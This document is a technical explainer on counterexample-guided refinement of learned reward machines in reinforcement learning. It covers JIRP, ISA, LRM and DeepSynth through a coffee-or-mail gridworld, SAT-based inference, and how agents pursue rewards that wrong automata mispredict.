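# Counterexample-guided refinement as a correction for agents that exploit learned automata

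## Learning a task automaton and a policy at the same time

Counterexample-guided refinement is a method for correcting a learned model. The learner acts on its current model, stores any observation that contradicts it, and builds a new model that fits all the stored observations. In one line of work in reinforcement learning, the learner is an agent that seeks reward, and the model is a finite automaton, a machine with a few internal states that reads events one at a time and outputs the reward to expect. When the automaton is wrong, the agent may pursue nonexistent rewards or ignore real ones.

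In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for picking actions, with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, below 1, once per step of delay. A classic method, q-learning, keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When a step leads from s to s′ and yields reward r, the method moves q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. Most learners follow it but take a random action with some small probability ε, so that they eventually try every action.

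### Rewards that depend on history

Q-learning assumes that the reward for a step depends on that step alone, but in many tasks it also depends on earlier steps. For example, an agent that delivers coffee should earn its reward for entering the office only if it has already been to the coffee machine, and its position on the floor plan does not show whether it has. Researchers call such a reward non-Markovian.

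*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a remedy that they first proposed in 2018. A reward machine ("automaton" for short) is a finite automaton that reads a label and outputs a reward at each step. The label is the set of high-level events detected at that step, such as "coffee" or "office", and is empty at most steps. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses a version with a finite set of states, a start state, a transition function δ and an output function σ. If the machine is in state v and reads label ℓ, it outputs the reward σ(v, ℓ) and moves to state δ(v, ℓ).

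The state of the machine is a summary of the past, and it holds just as much of the past as the reward depends on. This is what makes ordinary q-learning usable again. Let the agent treat the pair (s, v), environment state and automaton state together, as its situation. Write L(s, a, s′) for the label of a step. The pairs then form a new decision process, the product, with these rules:

- The step from (s, v) to (s′, v′) under action a has the same probability as the step from s to s′ in the environment, provided that v′ = δ(v, L(s, a, s′)). Otherwise its probability is zero.
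- The reward for the step is σ(v, L(s, a, s′)).

These rules don't refer to earlier steps, so the reward is Markovian again. Any policy for the product earns the same expected return in the original environment. In practice, the agent keeps one table of Q-values for each automaton state.

A reward machine can express any Markovian reward with a single state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that reward machines can also express rewards that depend on which of a finite set of regular expressions the agent's history matches. Regular expressions describe the patterns that finite automata can recognize. A reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has visited a place.

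### Coffee or mail

Most of what follows uses a small office world, a simplified version of the gridworld that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced and later papers reuse. The agent must fetch coffee (c) or mail (m) and then reach the office (o). Doing so gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward. From the start, the office is 4 steps away directly, 10 via the coffee and 6 via the mail. For example, an open grid has these distances if the office is four cells east of the start, the mail is one cell north of the midpoint between them, and the coffee is three cells south of that midpoint.

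The true machine, A, has two states:

| State | Label | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v0 (nothing fetched) | c or m | 0 | v1 |
| v0 | o, or empty | 0 | v0 |
| v1 (something fetched) | o | 1 | episode ends |
| v1 | anything else | 0 | v1 |

With γ = 0.9, the mail route is worth 0.9⁵, about 0.59, because the reward comes on the sixth action and is discounted five times. The coffee route is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39, so the best policy fetches the mail.

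The product matters even in a world this small. When the agent is one cell west of the office in state v1, stepping east gives a reward of 1 immediately. In the same cell in state v0, stepping east gives no reward, and the agent does better to turn back for the mail, which is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The best action depends on the state as well as the cell, so a single table of q-values indexed only by position could not represent both cases.

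### When the automaton is wrong

Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent the reward machine, on the grounds that somebody has to program the reward anyway. Xu and colleagues take the harder case, where the agent observes rewards but has to infer the machine that produces them.

Each episode produces a trace (λ, ρ), where λ is the sequence of labels and ρ is the sequence of observed rewards. If the agent collects the mail on its way to the office, the labels are ∅, ∅, m, ∅, ∅, o and the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The hypothesis H is the learner's current guess at the correct reward machine, and H(λ) is the sequence of rewards it predicts for λ. Suppose that H has a single state and outputs 1 whenever the agent enters the office, whether or not the agent is carrying anything. If the agent now walks straight to the office, the labels are ∅, ∅, ∅, o. H predicts the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1, but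 the agent receives 0, 0, 0, 0. A trace is a counterexample if its observed rewards differ from the predicted ones, H(λ) ≠ ρ. The sample X is the stored set of counterexamples that every new hypothesis must fit, and after this walk it contains one trace.

The hypothesis "entering the office is rewarded" makes an over-prediction on the direct walk, since it predicts more reward for that label sequence than the environment gives. An under-prediction is the reverse. For example, a hypothesis that gives a reward of 1 for coffee followed by the office and ignores mail predicts 0 for a walk by way of the mail, but the environment gives 1. One hypothesis can make both errors on different sequences. A hypothesis that rewards only picking up coffee over-predicts at the coffee machine and under-predicts at the office.

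An agent exploits the automaton when it behaves in a way that is good according to the hypothesis but poor according to the true reward. If the hypothesis is that entering the office gives a reward, the direct walk has a value of 0.9³, about 0.73, which is higher than that of the mail route. An agent that plans with this hypothesis will take the direct walk and receive no reward. It is maximising the only reward function it has, without any intent to cheat.

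Some agents use H less directly. In the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, known as JIRP after the title of their paper, the agent updates the q-values of its current automaton state with the reward it observed. It also makes counterfactual updates to the q-values of every other automaton state, using the reward that H predicts because it has no observation for those states. Suppose H is correct and the agent enters the office without mail. The agent updates the q-values for v0 with the observed reward of 0 and those for v1 with the predicted reward of 1, so it learns the value of entering the office with mail before it has ever carried any. This greatly reduces the experience the agent needs when H is right. When H is wrong, the same updates base the agent's estimates on rewards that nobody has observed. A one-state hypothesis has no other state to update, so it cannot mislead a JIRP agent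 in this way, though it would mislead an agent that plans.

### The loop

JIRP gave the method its standard form, which comes down to five steps:

1. The agent acts for one episode, guided by the q-values for the current state of H, and updates them as it goes.
2. It compares the observed rewards ρ with the predicted rewards H(λ).
3. If they differ at any step, it stores the trace in the sample X. If they agree, it keeps H and plays another episode.
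4. It infers a new hypothesis, the smallest reward machine that reproduces the rewards of every trace in X.
5. It resumes acting with the new hypothesis, in the basic version with fresh q-values.

Xu and colleagues prove that with long enough episodes and unlimited time this loop reaches an optimal policy. Their experiments suggest that it can also be quick. In a simulated driving task, the vehicle earned a reward of 1 after a fixed period only if it had reached its destination and stopped for exactly one time unit at each intersection where it lacked the right of way. JIRP found optimal policies within 100,000 training steps. It was compared with q-learning that also recorded which labels had already occurred, and with a hierarchical learner built on neural networks. Both were still earning almost no reward after as many as two million steps. In a 9 × 12 office world with four delivery tasks,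 JIRP found optimal policies within 150,000 steps, while the other two methods had reached about 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000. The event detector in these simulations made no mistakes, which is the best case for the method.

In one typical run of the driving experiment, JIRP ended with a machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every attainable label sequence, meaning every sequence that some actions can produce in the environment with probability above zero. In the coffee-or-mail world, the label c followed immediately by o is unattainable because the two places are five steps apart. A hypothesis can therefore predict anything for that sequence without making an agent perform worse.

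Later systems have kept the loop. The baseline algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) reuses the inference step of Xu and colleagues when it finds a counterexample. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) infer a new machine whenever the agent produces a trace that the current one probably does not account for.

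The five steps check the hypothesis only against the label sequence the agent has just produced, so a badly wrong hypothesis can survive until the agent produces a sequence that contradicts it. The exposure probability p is the chance that one episode of the current policy produces a counterexample. If the policy stays fixed for n episodes, the chance of at least one counterexample is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that walks straight to the office because its hypothesis says that entering the office gives a reward has p = 1, and its first episode refutes the hypothesis. For an agent that knows only about coffee, p depends on how often it carries mail to the office without fetching coffee first. The method's value therefore depends on which errors the agent's own behaviour exposes.

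### Where the method comes from

The techniques involved are much older than reward machines. E. Mark Gold studied how to identify automata from given data, and Xu and colleagues credit his 1978 paper with the result that deciding whether some automaton with at most k states fits a set of examples is NP-complete (no known algorithm is fast on every such problem). Gold's learner works with the data it is given, whereas Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, let the learner request data through two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the target language. In an equivalence query, it asks whether its current hypothesis is correct and, if not, receives a string on which the hypothesis fails. Textbooks such as de la Higuera (2014) call an oracle that answers both kinds a minimally adequate teacher. Angluin's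 algorithm, L\*, spread well beyond language learning, and Fisman, in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, singles out system design and verification among its uses. Verification also has its own refinement loop, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A tool checks a simplified model of a program. If it finds a path to an error that the real program cannot follow, it uses this spurious path to refine the model and then checks again.

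In these older settings, the hypothesis's predictions do not bias the search for disagreement. Angluin's teacher returns a counterexample whenever one exists, and a model checker goes through every path of its model. Replacing the teacher with random tests would still be fairly safe. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compared equivalence queries with Valiant's criterion for learning from random samples, which requires the learner to be approximately correct with high probability. Under that criterion the samples come from a fixed distribution, so an error that many tests miss probably concerns something rare.

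This reassurance no longer holds when the tester is a reward-seeking agent. The agent tests the hypothesis H on label sequences produced by its policy, which is derived from H, so a sequence may be rare in the tests only because H assigns it a low value. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) makes the difference precise. It uses L\* with the environment as the teacher, in a setting where the agent already knows the transition probabilities and can reset at will. If the agent picks its actions uniformly at random and H is not equivalent to the true machine, it finds a counterexample with probability 1. If it instead follows the best policy for H, then with probability 1 it either finds a counterexample or earns the long-run average reward that H predicts. It can earn that reward even if H is wrong about everything the agent does not do.

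Parac and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. They observe that traces from a policy that exploits a given machine (meaning only that it uses one) "concentrate on near-optimal paths and lack diversity". The agent may collect successful traces along a single path but hardly any of the failed or unfinished attempts that the inference step needs to place the intermediate states. They respond by generating extra example traces from the current machine. This helps preserve what the machine already encodes, since their learner may discard infrequent traces as noise. It cannot expose a mistake in the machine, because the extra traces contain the same mistake.

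## From a mispredicted reward to a new automaton

An observed reward that differs from the predicted one shows that the learner's reward machine is wrong, but not where. The output at that step may be wrong, or an earlier transition may have put the machine in the wrong state. JIRP keeps the trace, discards the machine and searches for a new one, without trying to locate the error.

### One pass through the loop

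Xu and colleagues give the basic version in nine lines of pseudocode (Algorithm 2). Lines 1 to 4 set up an initial hypothesis, its q-values and an empty sample, then start the loop over episodes.

Line 5 runs an episode in which the agent uses the q-values for the current state of H to choose its actions. The rewards come from the environment but the states come from H, so after one wrong transition the agent may use the q-values for the wrong state for the rest of the episode.

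Line 6 tests whether H(λ) ≠ ρ by comparing the two reward sequences step by step. A hypothesis that gives a reward only for picking up coffee predicts the right total for a coffee run but puts the reward at the wrong step, so the trace is still a counterexample. An exact test makes sense only if the same labels always earn the same rewards, and learners built for noisy rewards relax it. The test also runs only after the episode ends, so if the mismatch came early, every later counterfactual update in that episode used a machine that the agent's observations had already refuted.

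Line 7 stores the trace, line 8 infers the smallest machine that fits the sample, and line 9 resets all the q-values. The agent then starts again with only the sample, even though much of what it had learned about moving around the grid was correct.

### Why the machine must be the smallest

If line 8 accepted any machine that fits the sample X, the learner could build one that memorises X, with a separate chain of states for each stored trace and a reward of 0 for everything else. That machine would be useless on new label sequences. Since there are infinitely many of these, the agent could go on refuting such machines forever.

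The demand for the fewest states rules this out. The true machine A produced all the observed rewards, so it fits every sample, and the smallest machine that fits can never have more states than A. Every new hypothesis also fits the traces that refuted the earlier ones, so no machine comes back once the agent has refuted it. If the rewards take finitely many values, there are finitely many machines of that size, and the relearning must stop at some point. (Whether the last machine is right depends on what the agent tries, which is a separate matter.)

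A machine with k states and L labels is a table of k·L entries, each holding a next state and a reward. With R possible rewards, there are (kR)^(kL) such tables, which sets a ceiling on the number of attempts the loop can need. For two states, the labels c, m and o, and rewards of 0 and 1, the ceiling is 4⁶ = 4,096. In practice the loop needs far fewer attempts, because one trace usually excludes many machines.

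A preference for few states also produces errors, since the smallest machine leaves out any event that the sample does not force it to use. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an office grid in which the agent cannot reach the office without passing the coffee machine. A learner trained only there infers that the task is only to enter the office. This mistake is harmless in that grid but matters when the automaton is used in another. They therefore trained on 50 randomly generated grids at once in their office tasks, and on 100 in a larger crafting world.

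### Asking for one state, then two

Line 8 takes the most computation because the learner has to search a very large number of candidate machines. Checking each one is easy, since the learner only has to run it on the stored traces. The driving task from the previous section has three yes-or-no events and so eight possible labels. For a four-state machine over eight labels with rewards of 0 and 1, there are 8³², or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible tables. Xu and colleagues note that Gold's NP-completeness result applies directly to reward machines.

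What they suggest is a SAT solver. This is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values of true and false that satisfy it or proves that none exist. For a given k, the learner writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some machine with k states fits the sample. A common way to do this uses three kinds of variable:

- x(u, p) is true if the machine is in state p after reading the sequence u, where u is the beginning of some stored trace.
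- t(p, ℓ, q) is true if label ℓ takes the machine from state p to state q.
- w(p, ℓ, r) is true if the machine outputs reward r when it reads ℓ in state p.

The formula requires exactly one next state and one reward for each state and label. It puts the machine in its start state before the first label. If x(u, p) and t(p, ℓ, q) are true, x(uℓ, q) must also be true, so the states follow the transitions. If the environment gave reward r for the label ℓ after u, then x(u, p) implies w(p, ℓ, r), so the machine's outputs match the observed rewards.

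The learner tries k = 1, then k = 2, and so on, and stops at the first formula that has a solution. The t and w variables that are true in that solution define the new machine, and the failure at k − 1 proves that no smaller machine fits. A binary search over k also works, because adding an unused state to a machine that fits gives a larger machine that fits.

### The coffee example, trace by trace

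Most labels in the coffee-or-mail world are empty. For now, we assume that an empty label gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged, and we omit it from the notation. The trace (c o; 0 1) then means that the agent fetched coffee, received a reward of 0, entered the office and received a reward of 1.

Suppose the first hypothesis predicts no reward, and the agent happens to take the coffee route. The sample is now (c o; 0 1), and the solver succeeds at k = 1 with a single state that outputs 0 for c and 1 for o. This automaton rewards every office visit. With one state it has no memory, so it cannot make the reward depend on the coffee, and nothing in the sample requires it to. Its output for mail is arbitrary because no stored trace contains m.

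Now the agent enters the office without fetching anything, which gives the trace (o; 0). One state is no longer enough, since it would have to output both 0 and 1 for o. With two states, v0 (the start) and v1, the solver has to reason as follows. The trace (o; 0) fixes the output for o in v0 at 0. In the trace (c o; 0 1), the same label earns 1, so the machine must be in a different state by then, and only c can have taken it there. Hence c leads from v0 to v1, and o earns 1 in v1. Everything else is open:

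| State | c | m | o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v0 | reward 0, go to v1 | open | reward 0, next state open |
| v1 | open | open | reward 1, next state open |

The table holds six rewards and six next states. The two traces determine four of these twelve values. The other eight have two options each, so 2⁸ = 256 different two-state machines fit the sample, all of them minimal. The true machine is among them, but the solver returns whichever one it finds first.

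One open value is the next state after an empty-handed visit to the office. If the solver sets it to v1, that visit has the same effect on the machine as picking up coffee, so the machine rewards a second visit. It predicts the rewards 0, 1 for the labels o, o, but the environment gives 0, 0. The agent can easily produce these labels by stepping out of the office and back in. Another open value is the next state after a rewarded visit. If the machine stays in v1, it gives a reward every time the agent returns, but this makes no difference in this world because the first rewarded visit ends the episode.

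More traces narrow the choice:

| Trace added | What it settles | Two-state machines left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (o o; 0 0) | an empty-handed visit leaves the machine in v0 | 128 |
| (m o; 0 1) | mail pays 0 and leads from v0 to v1 | 32 |
| (c m o; 0 0 1) | mail after coffee pays 0 and changes nothing | 8 |
| (c c o; 0 0 1) | a second coffee pays 0 and changes nothing | 2 |

The last two machines differ only in what follows a rewarded visit, so both are correct on every attainable label sequence. Six traces are therefore enough. Fewer are needed if the solver happens to return a correct machine sooner, because a trace is added to the sample only if the current hypothesis gets it wrong.

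Storing only mispredicted traces has a drawback. Suppose the solver's first two-state machine happens to be right about the second office visit. When the agent makes such a visit, prediction and observation agree, so JIRP does not store the trace. Later a mail run refutes the machine. The solver can again choose v1 after an empty-handed visit, so the learner can adopt a machine that contradicts something the agent has already seen, and the agent must then see it again. Storing every trace would prevent this, but the formulas would grow with every episode.

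The empty labels omitted from the shorthand also affect which machines fit the traces. In full, the coffee run is four empty labels, c, four more empty labels and o, and the direct walk is three empty labels and o. A two-state machine can fit both traces by switching state at every empty label, ignoring coffee, and giving a reward for the office only in its start state. It is back in the start state after the coffee run's eight empty labels, so it gives a reward of 1, and in the other state after the direct walk's three, so it gives 0. A machine that keeps track of the coffee also needs two states, so preferring the smallest machine does not settle which of the two is learned. The learner of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues has a setting that excludes this kind of solution by forbidding transitions that depend only on the absence of events.

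### Batches, transfer and merging

Running a solver after every counterexample and relearning every q-value is slow, so Xu and colleagues give a second version, Algorithm 3, with three changes.

The first is batching, in which the learner saves new counterexamples and infers a new machine only after every N episodes, if it has found any. N was 100 in the driving task and 30 in the office world. Batching replaces up to N solver runs with one, and a batch of varied traces can determine several unknown values at once.

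The drawback of batching is that the agent keeps acting on a machine that its observations have already contradicted. If the contradiction comes in the first driving episode of a batch, the agent plays 99 more episodes of 100 steps each before it learns a new machine. Those 9,900 steps are a substantial delay in an experiment where JIRP needed at most 100,000 to find an optimal policy. In the office world, the worst case is 29 episodes of 1,000 steps, nearly a fifth of the 150,000 steps that JIRP needed there. The agent still learns from the rewards it observes during these steps, but its counterfactual updates keep using refuted predictions. Many of the extra counterexamples may also repeat the same trace, which adds nothing to the sample.

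The batch sizes also limited how often JIRP could relearn its machine, though Xu and colleagues do not report how often it did. If every episode ran its full length, JIRP could replace its machine at most ten times in the first 100,000 driving steps and at most five times in the first 150,000 office steps, so it needed only a handful of machines.

The second change is to transfer q-values. A state in the old machine and a state in the new one are equivalent if the machines would output the same rewards from those states onward for every possible label sequence. When the learner finds such a pair, it copies the old state's q-table to the new state. This is justified by a theorem that equivalent states have the same optimal q-values, but the theorem assumes that both machines encode the true rewards. When both machines are wrong, the copied table is only a starting point. This does no harm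 in the long run, because q-learning can recover from any starting values, and the convergence guarantee still holds with both batching and transfer.

Equivalence is a strict condition. The new start state is never equivalent to the old one, because the two machines give different rewards on the counterexample that caused the change. In the coffee example, the one-state machine rewards every office visit. State v1 of the next machine can inherit the one-state machine's table if v1 also rewards every visit and the machine never leaves v1. If the solver instead sends the machine back to v0 after a rewarded visit, the states are not equivalent and the agent loses the table. The episode ends after that visit, so the solver's choice of next state is arbitrary and has no effect on the task, but it determines whether the agent keeps its experience.

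The third change replaces the solver with state merging. The method, RPNI-RM, adapts an older algorithm, RPNI (Regular Positive Negative Inference). It first builds a tree-shaped machine with one state for each prefix of the stored traces. It then tries to merge states and undoes any merge that makes the machine contradict the sample. For the traces (c o; 0 1) and (o; 0), the tree has a root and three other states, reached by c, by c o and by o. Merging the state after c with the root would require two different rewards for o, so the learner undoes that merge. It can merge the other two with the root, which leaves two states.

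The machine still has no transitions for mail in either state or for a second coffee after the first. RPNI-RM sends these to an extra sink state with a fixed, arbitrary output. If that output is 0, the machine predicts that an agent that picks up mail will receive no further reward, whatever it does next. The sink also brings the machine to three states, one more than necessary.

State merging takes time polynomial in the size of the sample, but it does not always find the smallest machine. The counting argument for why relearning must stop relied on finding the smallest one, so the convergence guarantee no longer holds. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the policies usually still converge to optimal ones. Because all their experiments used state merging, the fast results in the driving and office tasks are evidence only for the version without the guarantee.

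### What other learners count as a contradiction

JIRP relearns only in response to rewards. Three other learners from about the same time use the same cycle of acting and relearning, but with different triggers. Like JIRP, they work with whatever traces the agent produces, whereas learners based on L\* can query particular traces.

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2019), in *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced ISA, which they extended in the 2020 paper. Its automaton has an accepting state for "task completed" and a rejecting state for "task failed", and its transitions carry logical conditions such as "coffee and not office". At every step the environment reveals whether the episode has ended and whether the agent reached the goal. There are three ways to contradict the automaton:

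- The agent reaches the goal and the automaton is not in its accepting state. Since only the goal pays, this is an under-prediction.
- The agent hits a dead end, for example by stepping on a decoration, and the automaton is not in its rejecting state.
- The episode is still going on and the automaton is already in its accepting or rejecting state. If it is the accepting state, this is an over-prediction.

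The dead ends give ISA information that rewards alone do not contain. A failed attempt and an unfinished one both receive a reward of 0, so JIRP need not distinguish them until a later reward depends on the difference. ISA also checks for contradictions at every step and ends the episode at the first one, so the agent does not keep learning from a refuted automaton as it does in JIRP.

ISA infers a new automaton with ILASP, a system that learns logic programs from examples. If no automaton with the current number of states fits, ISA adds a state and tries again, much as JIRP increases k. It waits for the first successful episode before learning any automaton, because otherwise the learner kept refining the paths to failure in tasks with many dead ends.

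How much an agent can keep when its automaton changes depends on how it uses the automaton. One version of ISA has a q-function for each automaton state, as JIRP does, and resets them all. Another version learns a separate policy for each condition, such as "reach the coffee", and a controller that chooses among them. A new automaton often contains many of the old conditions, so Furelos-Blanco and colleagues keep those policies and reset only the controller. For a new condition, they copy the policy of the most similar old one. In one run they plot, ISA learned a new automaton at around episode 300. The version with separate policies recovered quickly, while the version that reset everything took some episodes longer.

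Mispredicted rewards do not help refine an automaton whose purpose is memory. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues) studies agents that see only the room they are in. In one environment, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in either the red room or the blue room, and eating it gives a reward of 1. A machine that outputs 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie predicts every reward correctly, so JIRP would never replace it. But the machine does not help an agent that has found the red room empty remember that the cookie must be in the blue room.

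Their learner, LRM, therefore looks for a machine that predicts the next label. For each machine state u and label ℓ, it records the set N(u, ℓ) of labels that have come next. It scores a machine by summing log |N(u, ℓ)| over all the steps of the stored traces, so a lower score means that the machine leaves fewer possibilities open. A contradiction is a next label outside the recorded set, such as a cookie in the red room when the machine's state implies that the cookie is in the blue room. LRM then adds the trace and runs Tabu search, which repeatedly moves to the best unvisited machine that differs from the current one in one transition. It adopts the result only if the score is lower, and the agent then learns its policy from scratch. LRM can therefore keep the old machine after a contradiction, which the basic version of JIRP cannot do.

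LRM sets the machine's reward outputs to the average of the observed rewards, and a wrong output does not trigger a search for a new machine. LRM also misses changes that affect only the probabilities of labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a world in which a hidden force usually drags the agent downwards until the agent presses a button. The agent needs to remember whether it has pressed the button, but the same labels are possible either way, so LRM may never find a machine that tracks this.

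*DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) learns a new automaton when a label occurs for the first time, without testing any predictions. The automaton records the order in which the agent encounters objects on the screen. The agent also earns a small bonus for each label that is new in the current episode. A SAT-based search, starting from one state, looks for the smallest automaton that accepts the traces. It rejects candidates that allow short label sequences absent from the traces. Each new automaton extends the old one, so the agent keeps its neural networks, one per automaton state, and adds more.

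This trigger works before the agent has earned any reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves, so a learner like JIRP, which starts by predicting 0 everywhere, gets no counterexample until then. In Hasanbeig and colleagues' comparison, the reward-machine learners made no progress, while DeepSynth found the key and then a door. DeepSynth without the bonus also failed, so the new trigger alone does not explain the success.

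DeepSynth's weakness is that its trigger, as described, cannot fire again once every label has occurred. If the automaton is wrong about the order of familiar events, the neural networks have to correct for it by learning from the real rewards which branches to avoid. The automata also tend to be larger than the task requires. In five of seven crafting tasks, DeepSynth's automaton had more states than the task's own, and in three of those five it had six states instead of three.

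| Learner | Trigger | Inference | Kept from the old policy | Reported counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JIRP, basic | any reward differs from the prediction | SAT solver, smallest machine | nothing | none |
| JIRP, Algorithm 3 | the same, checked every N episodes | SAT solver, or state merging | tables of equivalent states | none |
| ISA | goal, dead end or unfinished episode does not match the automaton's state | ILASP, fewest states | nothing, or the policies for each condition | 3.6 to 116.8 counterexamples per task |
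| LRM | next label outside the recorded set | Tabu search, lowest cost found | nothing | none |
| DeepSynth | a label that never occurred before | SAT-based search, smallest automaton that passes its checks | all networks | none |

Counterexample counts are available only for ISA. In the 2020 experiments, ISA used an average of 8.7 counterexamples to learn the final automaton for delivering coffee, 29.0 for delivering coffee and mail, and 54.9 for visiting four places in order. The hardest crafting task, a sequence of five subgoals, required 116.8. On that task, ILASP ran for an average total of 1.7 hours in the runs that finished, and in 9 of 20 runs it exceeded the two-hour limit for a single automaton. Every counterexample after the first success triggers a new inference, so the counterexample counts are also close to the number of times ISA relearned the automaton.

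Irrelevant events add to the counterexamples and time needed to learn an automaton. In the coffee example, one more irrelevant event would add four open values to the table and multiply the number of fitting machines by 16. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues removed the irrelevant events from the coffee-and-mail task in their 2019 experiments, ISA needed 46% fewer counterexamples and 92% less time to compute the automata.

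The counts also show which way the automata were wrong. The crafting tasks have no dead ends, and ISA leaves out the rejecting state when it has encountered none. A counterexample from an unfinished episode must therefore be an over-prediction, meaning the automaton accepted too early. In the hardest task, over-predictions made up 115.6 of the 116.8 counterexamples on average. The other 1.2 were successes that the automaton failed to recognise, including the first success, which ISA needs in order to start.

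## Rewards the automaton wrongly predicts

The learner's bias toward small automata makes over-predictions likely. For example, a single successful coffee run can lead it to produce an automaton that predicts a reward for every office visit. In larger tasks, the shortage of failed attempts that Parac and colleagues describe can also cause over-predictions.

The harm an over-prediction does and how soon the agent encounters a counterexample both depend on how the agent uses the machine. The agent may plan with the machine's predictions, learn q-values from them, use the machine as its memory, or receive extra rewards computed from the machine. Many agents do several of these at once.

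### Planning with the hypothesis

Rens and colleagues' agent knows the environment's transition probabilities, so once L\* has produced a hypothesis H, the agent can compute the best policy for the product of H and the environment before taking a step. It does this with Storm, a program that analyses probabilistic models. Observed rewards don't affect this policy. The agent uses them only to check H, and it returns to learning when they differ from H's predictions.

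If H is the one-state machine that rewards every office visit, a planner takes the direct walk and refutes H in its first episode. A q-learner that relies on observed rewards may take much longer. A JIRP agent makes no counterfactual updates with a one-state machine, so it never learns to value the direct walk, and it refutes H only if it happens to enter the office with neither coffee nor mail. This will probably happen early, while the agent still wanders at random. But it may find the mail first and settle on a route that turns north for the mail at the midpoint. If it then acts at random one time in ten and chooses among four directions, it steps east at the midpoint in about one episode out of 40. From there it is likely to reach the office empty-handed. The settled q-learner therefore needs dozens of episodes to expose the error, though it earns the real reward in most of them.

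### Predicted rewards in the q-values

Counterfactual updates can mislead a q-learner once the machine has two states. After the first mail run in the previous section, 32 two-state machines still fitted the sample. One of them differs from the true machine A only in that it gives a reward of 1 for picking up mail when the agent is already carrying something.

Let x be the midpoint cell, just south of the mail, and let q₀ and q₁ be the q-tables for v0 and v1. All entries start at 0, and γ is 0.9 as before. The learning rate, which is the fraction of the way that each update moves an estimate, is 0.5, as in the tabular experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues. The agent arrives at x with nothing in hand, steps north onto the mail, steps back south to x, and steps north again. The updates that matter are these:

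| Step | Entry | Reward used | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x to mail, empty-handed | q₀(x, north) | 0, observed | 0 |
| the same step | q₁(x, north) | 1, predicted | 0.5 |
| mail to x, carrying mail | q₁(mail, south) | 0, observed | 0.225 |
| x to mail, carrying mail | q₁(x, north) | 0, observed | 0.351 |

On the first step north, H correctly predicts a reward of 0 for v0, but the same step raises q₁(x, north) to 0.5 because of a reward that nobody has observed. One of the shortest ways from the mail to the office leads back through x. If the agent takes it, the greedy action at x is to go north again, and the agent receives 0 where H predicts 1. This is a counterexample, but JIRP checks the trace only at the end of the episode. Until then, the only positive estimates at x and the mail cell are for steps between them. Each observed 0 shrinks those estimates without bringing them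 to zero, so the agent keeps stepping on and off the mail until a random action takes it elsewhere.

The agent can also avoid x by leaving the mail cell to the east. It then delivers the mail and earns 1, and H predicts every reward correctly. But each delivery repeats the counterfactual update, so q₁(x, north) wrongly rises to 0.5 after one delivery, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. After that, a single random step south from the mail is enough to start the same back-and-forth.

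A planner using this H would pursue the nonexistent reward. Under H, starting from the mail cell, stepping off and on forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), about 4.74, while going to the office is worth only 0.81.

### The automaton as memory

The state of H determines which q-table the agent uses, so H is in effect the agent's memory of the episode. If H merges two states of the true machine, the agent must act the same way after histories that call for different actions. This can happen even if every update uses an observed reward.

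In the driving task of Xu and colleagues, for example, a vehicle on a road without right of way must stop at the intersection for exactly one time unit. The true machine has one state for a vehicle travelling on such a road and another for a vehicle that has just stopped there. The vehicle's position is the same before and after the stop, so only the machine's state distinguishes the two situations. If H merges the two states, a policy that always stops at this position stays there forever, and a policy that never stops breaks the rule. A policy that stops with probability w at each step stops for exactly one time unit with probability w(1 − w), which is at most 1/4. On a route with three such intersections, the vehicle obeys the rules at most one time in 64.

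A hypothesis of this kind also mispredicts some rewards. It is in the same state after one stop as after two, so it predicts the same reward for both, but the true machine allows one stop and penalizes two. The agent can therefore find a counterexample by driving. Until it does, more practice will not help, because no setting of the q-values makes the vehicle stop exactly once.

### Extra rewards computed from the automaton

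Reward shaping gives an agent intermediate rewards so it does not have to rely on a single reward at the end. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute these from the machine alone. They assume that the agent could choose any label at will, as if it were an action, and calculate v(u), the best return then available from each machine state u. The potential Φ(u) is −v(u), or 0 once the episode is over. For a step from u to u′, the agent receives γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) on top of the ordinary reward.

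For the true machine in the coffee-or-mail world, v is 0.9 in v0 and 1 in v1. An uneventful step earns an extra 0.09 when the agent is carrying nothing and 0.1 when it is carrying an item. Entering the office with an item earns 2 instead of 1. The incorrect machine also rewards picking up mail while carrying an item. In this machine, the agent could repeat the label m forever, so v is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in v1 and 9 in v0. An uneventful step while carrying an item then earns 1, and finishing the task earns 11.

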